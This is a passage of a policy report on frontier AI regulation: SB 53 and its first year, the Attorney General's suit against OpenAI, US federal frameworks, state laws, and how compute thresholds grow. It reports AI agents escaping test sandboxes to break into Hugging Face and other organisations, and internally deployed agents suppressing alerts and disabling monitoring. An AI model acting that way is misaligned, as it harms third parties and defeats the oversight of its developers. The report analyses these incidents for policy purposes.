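Political resistance was also weaker than in the EU, where company heads had asked for a two-year pause. California's largest developers had already got a narrower bill and mostly accepted it. The law's modest content helped the state put it in place quickly, since mandatory audits and pre-release testing would have required auditors and testing standards. SB 1047 would have delayed its audit requirement until 2026.

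### The first year

| Milestone | Date | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (signature) | 29 September 2025 | 0 |
| First binding duty | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| Power to enforce | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| First internal-use summaries due on the default schedule | about 1 April 2026 | about 184 |
| Working channel at Cal OES | opening date unclear | |
| First report received | not public | |
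| First annual report by Cal OES | 1 January 2027 | 459 |

In California, the duties and the power to punish breaches began on the same day. In the EU, the power to punish breaches began a year after the duties. At the US federal level, BIS already had its enforcement powers before anyone owed a report.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework written for the new law. The first dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Attorney General does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint.

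In this dispute, the Attorney General would have had to prove that OpenAI violated a framework that OpenAI itself wrote and can interpret and change. A company that changes its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less or to be vague. Public criticism counters this incentive, and a company that wants a good reputation may still write a demanding framework.

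Much less is known about the reports to Cal OES. SB 53 gives the office no deadline for opening its reporting channels, although companies owed incident reports from 1 January. The incident form can be simple, since the statute, in the codified version on Counsel Stack, requires only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A large developer on the default schedule should have sent three internal-use summaries by the end of October 2026. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them.

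*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study from November 2026 (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the system was still immature. It describes the choices that California makes "at the beginning of implementation", including the basic question of how to sort the information it receives about incidents, ten months after Cal OES was due to start receiving reports. One contributor to the study, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. Two others have since joined companies that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of the 2025 working group, is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI.

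### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July. If the attack met the law's definition of a critical safety incident and the 15-day reporting period began no later than that date, a report was due to Cal OES by 5 August.

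Whether the attack was a critical safety incident is doubtful. The law recognises four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

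Nobody reported deaths or injuries, and Hugging Face said that the attackers accessed five customer datasets, which would amount to far less than $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only remaining criterion. The agents clearly subverted OpenAI's controls by bypassing the barriers that kept them off the internet. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one measured hacking ability, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

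It is harder to say whether the agents deceived OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Using stolen credentials deceives the company whose system accepts them, in this case Hugging Face. OpenAI could also have argued that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That would be hard to defend, given that several hundred agents attacked another company on their own, but the law leaves the first judgement to the developer.

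OpenAI's later disclosures fit the definition better. According to the Associated Press, the company reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they did so by deception and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI would have owed a report within 15 days of discovering the incident, but neither condition has been publicly established.

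There seems to be no public confirmation that OpenAI reported any of this to Cal OES. In CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, a spokesman mentioned notifications to affected organisations and published findings, but not Cal OES. The omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI did not report, because a company has little reason to list every filing. The exemption from the records law does not forbid Cal OES from saying that it received a report, and the European Commission confirmed one from OpenAI in September 2026.

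The same doubt applies to Anthropic, whose models broke out of their test environments and into three outside organisations. These were among the best-known failures of control that year, and it is possible that none of them met California's definition. OpenAI itself asked for an amendment in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack almost exactly. (Engadget writes that OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024, which must mean SB 1047, since SB 53 did not exist until 2025.)

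California's law is broader than the EU's in one respect. SB 53 covers any frontier model from the start of training, while the EU's safety duties apply only once a model is on the market. OpenAI therefore could not have argued that SB 53 didn't apply because the model mainly responsible for the attack was unreleased.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice said in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. Bonta sued on 16 November, 319 days after SB 53 took effect.

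News reports describe two claims, neither for SB 53 penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists a public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint could still rely on SB 53 without seeking its fines, because breaching another statute can make a business practice "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

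Bonta had good reasons to lead with other laws. He wants court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models, and SB 53 provides only for fines. Under the older laws, he also does not have to prove that each incident met SB 53's narrow definition. But the penalties are smaller. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the suit names two, OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, compared with up to $80 million for 80 violations of SB 53. A court may count differently, though, and Bonta is also asking OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

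The allegation most relevant to a disclosure law is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. No court has tested the complaint's allegations. Many of the unpublished cases may have been minor, and SB 53 does not require a company to publish its incidents.

Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that it does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). This suggests that Cal OES had not given the Attorney General a full set of incident reports, either because OpenAI had not filed many or because Cal OES had not shared them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit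 appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

### Trust without much verification

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

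The text supports this criticism, since SB 53 provides for no inspections or audits and gives Cal OES no power to demand documents or test a model. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must explain the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can ask for that version, but somebody first has to suspect a problem. Bonta's investigation fits the prediction fairly well, since it followed a public attack and relied on his general powers.

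Whistleblowers are a weaker safeguard than the law's supporters suggested. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds test environments and notices that agents can escape from them might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, so the gap is smaller than "illusion" implies.

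Defenders of the law reply that it was never meant to settle which safety practices are best. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented it as a way to generate evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues further argue that policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose what they do, they argue, produces the information needed for better rules. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

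This is a good argument for letting companies write their own frameworks. Nobody in 2025 could have written a reliable list of required safety practices, and a published framework is useful even if the state never checks it, because researchers and rivals can criticise it. Legal liability also helps, since a company now risks a fine for lying about its risk management. ARI accepts that the law holds developers to their own commitments.

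The argument is weaker for incidents, because the company already has the evidence and the law could have required it to report more. California could have required a confidential report whenever a model broke into someone else's system, without deciding how developers should prevent that. The defenders partly agree. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and that it needs a stronger system for evaluating models.

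California has started to add to the law. In 2026, Newsom signed an executive order on AI oversight that calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, two years after he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He also signed two bills intended to strengthen safeguards for AI systems. Another California proposal, SB 813, would bring in independent bodies to check developers. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53, and the federal government has tried to block such state rules.

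### What is due on 1 January 2027

SB 53 requires three reports around its first anniversary. Cal OES must summarise the incident reports it has reviewed, the Attorney General must summarise whistleblower reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier models and their developers.

The Cal OES report to the legislature and the governor should provide the first official information on how many incidents companies have reported. The information will be anonymised and aggregated, and because there are only a handful of large developers, the office may give very little detail to avoid identifying anyone. Even a bare total would be useful for comparison with the 80 incidents in Bonta's complaint. The report may come later than January 1, 2027, because the law's wording is "beginning January 1, 2027" for Cal OES and the stricter "on or before"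 for the Department of Technology. The report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries.

The Department of Technology must favour definitions that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. Its recommendations are not binding, and the legislature would have to pass another law to adopt them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change its threshold through a delegated act.

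## January 2025 to December 2026: United States rules after the revocation

No federal rule appears to have required AI developers to report their training runs since President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The government has relied on voluntary arrangements: testing agreements with the Commerce Department, a framework for reviewing models before release, and an accord on companies' internal controls. None of them uses a compute threshold. The new binding duties came from the states, first California and then New York and Illinois. Several bills in Congress would require developers to report to Commerce, but none had become law by early December 2026.

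In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers at the US firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore write that the United States has no single, comprehensive federal law on AI. BIS could still have sent a second confidential survey without publishing a rule. But the White House announced Commerce's January 2024 demand within three days, and nothing similar has surfaced since.

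| | Commerce testing agreements | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers training? | No, only models near or after release | Barely: a developer may ask about a model under development | Yes, but only through the company's own controls |
| Who is covered | Companies that sign | Models with strong hacking abilities, by a classified test | Companies that sign |
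| Time to start | About 10 months | 60 days to finish, about 3 months to the first known use | 93 days to the first deadline |
| Legal penalty for declining | None | None | None |

### Testing agreements with Commerce

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, Commerce's testing centre, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with the institute in August 2024 to give government testers access to major new models before and after public release. This was about ten months after Commerce announced that it would create the institute. The agreements did not rest on the 2023 order's reporting duty, so they could continue after Trump revoked the order.

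Testing gives the government better evidence of what a model can do than a questionnaire does, because its own staff see the results. But testing doesn't give the government advance notice of a training run or show who owns or plans to use large clusters.

### The framework for reviewing models before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after nearly signing a version in May but pulling out. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the final text cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30 to meet industry's concerns. Much of the pressure for an order came from models that could find software vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

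The order's text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified way to test the hacking abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which ones count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
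3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can work together to choose those partners, who use the early access to strengthen their defences.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to public release. If a company gave a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have access from 1 September, 61 days before the public.

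The Center for Data Innovation had asked BIS in 2024 for a trigger based on performance instead of compute, and the order adopts a version of that idea. This suits the order's purpose, since the government wants to find models that are good at hacking, whatever their size. But it makes the rule less predictable, because only the government can say whether a model passes a classified test. The Cravath lawyers similarly say that developers may see little of the threshold.

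The agencies met their 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). They finished four weeks faster than BIS, which took 88 days to send its survey. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, but a White House official said the administration would discuss it with companies on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

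The earliest known use came about a month later. In early September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. Another developer could therefore have gone first without the public knowing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework.

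### What a company risks by staying out

Legally, a company risks nothing. Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. (The clause does not mention reporting, so it would not stop BIS from sending another survey under a different law.)

It is less clear whether the framework is voluntary in practice. Days before the deadline, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) listed this among the open questions. The law firm Taft expects that taking part may become an industry norm (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, 2026).

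Anthropic's experience in the same month is the best reason to doubt it. After concerns that users could bypass the safeguards on its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so on 12 June it suspended access for everyone. More than 100 approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though limits on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States.

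The directive came before the framework existed, so it was not a punishment for refusing a review. But it showed that the government could use export controls to take a model off the market within days, and companies will take that into account when deciding whether to submit their next models. Cooperating may make a similar directive less likely. The Cravath lawyers agree, but warn that it is no guarantee.

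### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the two-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

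- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Of the voluntary arrangements, only the accord directly covers training. But the information goes to the company's own board, so the government still gets no notice of a run. The accord also creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

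At first the accord had no public timetable. Officials and the companies agreed on one at a meeting, apparently on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, 93 days after signing. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

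Amazon and Microsoft have not signed, and neither seems to have been harmed by that. Signing may carry more legal risk than declining, because a company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a claim that it misled the public.

### The Defense Production Act

The government could replace all of this with a compulsory survey while section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force. That section is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the law's powers.

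Congress extended the Defense Production Act's powers in a stopgap spending law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), or on 3 September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026), which lists defence production among the extended authorities. Neither article gives the new expiry date for the Defense Production Act. It is probably 11 December 2026, since the law funds the government until then and extends an unrelated environmental fee to the same day. If so, BIS will soon lose the power it used in 2024 unless Congress extends it again.

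A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the powers for longer, until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 on 15 April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would probably keep the power to demand information from AI companies. Its main restrictions apply to Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Under the bill, the President could use that power only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also strike "or appropriate" from the phrase "necessary or appropriate" in Title I, so an order would have to be necessary.

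The Congressional Research Service's summary mentions no cut to section 705, which is in Title VII, but it does describe a wider definition of national defence in that title, with more emphasis on public health. Because section 705 covers information that serves the purposes of the act, the wider definition would, if anything, help the government justify questions about biological risks. A narrower Title I removes some possible reasons for a survey, but not BIS's usual one, studying the condition of an industry.

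### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. She and the legislature had agreed to amend it, and the March 2026 amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers have to register from November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. That is 378 days after signing, about four times SB 53's 94 days, and about nine months after the amendments.

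New York needed more preparation because it was setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It also put the steps in a better order than California did, because companies register before their main duties begin and the state will know who they are when the first incident report is due. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

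Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law resembles SB 53 but adds audits, which start in 2028. The delay of about a year and a half seems reasonable, because companies have to find auditors who understand frontier models, and there are few of them. Neither New York nor Illinois appears to require notice of a training run.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, also concern outside checks by independent verification bodies and AI auditors, but neither covers reporting of training runs.

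### Federal attempts to override state laws

Since 2025 the administration and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI, mostly without a statute that could do so:

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband grant.
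- On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed a national standard for Congress to enact.
- In early June a draft House bill would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026)).
- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal regulation.

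Most of these dates come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, which covers the industry's side. EPIC, a privacy group, has argued at each step that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law.

Judging by the dates, none of this delayed a state law that uses a compute threshold. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the December order, SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 in the same month as the FTC's vote. States also kept proposing AI bills of all kinds. CCIA counted 1,134 in 2025, and the Cravath lawyers counted more than 1,800 by July 2026, although the two counts may use different definitions.

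Federal pressure may have had more effect in Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The governor had his own doubts about the original law, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason.

The closest example of a delayed frontier AI law is in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, then withdrew it in 2026. He plans to reintroduce it in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Keith does not say why Fiefia withdrew the bill, so federal pressure is only a possible explanation.

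The two sides disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, wants one national standard because companies struggle with conflicting state rules. Fiefia opposes a broad override but accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The National Governors Association took much the same position on 22 November (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Under that division, reports about the largest training runs would naturally go to the federal government, if a federal law provided for them.

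### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies much of SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations and the rule that fine-tuning counts towards it. It would move the reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Several changes fix weaknesses in the California law:

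- A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.
- Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.
- Large developers would send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, and could adopt another schedule only if the Under Secretary agreed.
- Smaller frontier developers could also face fines, of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

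Under this definition, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable. If the model was above the threshold, a report would have been due by 24 July at the latest, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, instead of by 5 August under SB 53.

The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, but registration would not give advance notice of training. The filing would cover the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, with no compute figure or plan. A newly covered developer would also get 90 days to file, and it would become a frontier developer only when it started training. In the earlier example of a run of 2 × 10^26 operations that starts on 10 June, a first-time frontier developer would not have to register until 8 September at the earliest, 24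 days after training ended.

The bill sets a more realistic sequence than the 2023 order did. Commerce would have 180 days to open a confidential channel for companies to report incidents. Registration, safety frameworks and the first audits would follow a year after enactment. But the bill also sets 180-day deadlines for three sets of regulations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and each needs public notice and comment. BIS took 229 days after its survey just to propose a rule. The incident channel could probably open on time because it does not depend on those regulations.

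In exchange, the July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Courts would have to settle whether "new" spares laws already in force.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan is rewriting the bill for the next Congress. Under her outline of 19 November, states could keep laws stricter than the federal one. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures about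 AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trump could still veto the bill.

Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), has also stayed in committee since a Republican introduced it on 25 June (LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026)).

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law-firm summary from 5 November, describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would review each developer and report any imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists within 72 hours. The summary mentions no duty to report training runs.

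| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Above $500 million a year from AI, or above $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| Incident reports go to | Cal OES | Commerce | Commerce |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce can issue an emergency order | Commerce must ask a federal judge |

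(The size test for Anthropic's draft comes from the policy framework of June 2026 on which the company based it. The description of the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act comes from BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.)

Both federal proposals would cover a well-funded laboratory that has little revenue. A company with $200 million in annual revenue that spends $2 billion a year on AI would count as large under either proposal, but not under California's law.

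The proposals differ most on who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, because the government's directive in June led the company to cut off all its users. The rule also has merit, because a company that reports a problem to Commerce would know that officials could not use the report to shut down its product without going to court. But going to court takes time, and there may be little time if a model is already attacking other systems.

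Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which puts it at odds with Trahan's revised bill.

Even if the new Congress enacted the July text of the FRONTIER Act as early as 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August 2027 to open its incident channel, and large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to register, more than three years after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

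## How growth in computing changed what the thresholds covered

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more computation, and neither the EU figure nor the American one has changed since 2023. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 operations in December 2023, four known models exceeded it. By the middle of 2025, just before the first duties applied, at least 33 did. No known model exceeded the American figure of 10^26 when it was introduced. xAI released the first model to exceed it four weeks after President Trump revoked the order that had introduced it.

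### Which models were above each line

The counts come from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the computation used to train AI models. Few developers publish their figures, so Epoch estimates most of them from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When it has only a model's scores on standard tests, it fits a curve linking compute to scores for models with known compute, and uses that curve to estimate the model's compute. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

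Each model in this table was the largest known when its developer announced it. The GPT-3 and PaLM figures come from Epoch AI's longer historical list, and the Grok 4 figure comes from an Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Announced | Estimated operations | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
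| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 | 5 |

If the Commission had included a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in its original proposal of April 2021, it would have covered no known model for almost two years. By the time of the political agreement, the largest model had been trained with five times that much compute.

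Sorting Epoch's list by the year of announcement gives the following counts:

| Period | New models above 10^25 | Running total | Of these, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 21 | 0 |
| First half of 2025 | 12 | 33 | 2 |

The last column is a minimum, since Epoch gives no figure for several recent models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch also rates its estimate for Claude Opus 4, the second model above 10^26, as speculative. The uncertainty is larger near the 10^25 threshold. Six of the 33 models are within 20% of it, and Epoch names another 22 that it thinks are below it but cannot rule out.

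The number of developers grew more slowly than these totals. Three companies (OpenAI, Google and Inflection) had a model above 10^25 at the end of 2023, and 12 did by mid-2025. That is within the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice assumed, although some of the 12, such as Aramco and ByteDance, may not offer these models in Europe. The Commission therefore has many more models to follow than in 2023, but the number of companies is still manageable.

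All 33 models predate the duties, so their providers did not have to notify the Commission in August 2025 and have until August 2027 to do so. The Commission will then receive a backlog of notifications covering every model the companies have not withdrawn by that date.

BIS was right in September 2024 that virtually no model in use had passed 10^26 operations. The largest model on Epoch's list at the time, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, was trained with half that much compute. But that soon stopped being true of models in training. On 100,000 H100s at 35% of peak performance, a run the size of Grok-3's takes 152 days and passes 10^26 on day 33. If xAI trained Grok-3 until its release on 17 February 2025, the run crossed the threshold in late October 2024, or around 20 December if it used twice as many chips. In either case, the first known run above 10^26 crossed the threshold while the 2023 order was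 in force and before BIS could realistically have collected its first quarterly notice.

### What a lead time costs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That is a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% interval is fourfold to sixfold. If growth continues at a yearly rate g, then over a lead time of d days the largest runs grow by

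g^(d/365)

so a lead time of 12 months lets them grow 5 times, and one of 24 months 25 times. For the intervals in earlier sections:

| Interval | Days | Growth at 4× a year | At 5× | At 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order to survey | 88 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| SB 53, signature to duties | 94 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| New York's RAISE Act, signature to duties | 378 | 4.2 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| EU agreement to duties | 603 | 9.9 | 14 | 19 |
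| EU agreement to fines | 968 | 40 | 71 | 116 |

The known models fit this reasonably well up to the summer of 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok-3, the largest run grew 22-fold in 23 months, or about fivefold a year. Between the EU agreement and the first EU duties, it grew tenfold (from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok 4), which is at the bottom of the range in the table.

In September 2026 Epoch's summary still listed Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run. Had the earlier growth trend continued, the largest run would by then have been more than six times bigger. Developers may have stopped scaling up single runs for a while, or they may have trained larger models without publishing enough for an estimate. Epoch's summary may also be out of date, since it lists a different largest data centre from the November dashboard. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but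 the EU's AI Office probably can, at least for models that companies sell in Europe.

Hardware hasn't limited the size of training runs. According to the dashboard, the largest known data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a company used all of it for one run at 35% of peak, the model would pass 10^25 operations in about five hours and 10^26 in just over two days. A developer who notified the Commission two weeks after crossing 10^25 would by then have used more than 60 times the threshold amount of compute, against about five times on the 100,000-chip cluster. Companies divide such a site between many jobs, so the 60-fold figure is an upper bound.

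Growth could also slow because training runs may stop getting longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to training time, and expects run lengths to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If that third disappeared and nothing replaced it, fivefold growth a year would become roughly threefold, and training compute would grow by a factor of about 9 over a 24-month lead time instead of 25. Developers could make up the difference with more chips.

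Cheaper chips also widen coverage, even if the largest runs stop growing. Epoch estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the hardware for 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At Epoch's rate, that cost would fall to a little over $30 million by 2026. The hardware for 10^25 operations would then cost about $3 million, so many more companies could afford a run of that size than in 2023.

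### Forecasts of the number of covered models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of models above each threshold from May 2025 onward. It first estimates the largest training run in each future year from investment in hardware, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that of the largest roughly as it has been since 2010, draws a sample of the expected number of models, and counts how many exceed a given threshold.

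Epoch's median forecast was about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment stalled and only one or two developers stayed near the frontier, it forecast about 10 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. If investment boomed, it forecast about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. These numbers count only distinct training runs of notable models, not later versions built on the same run.

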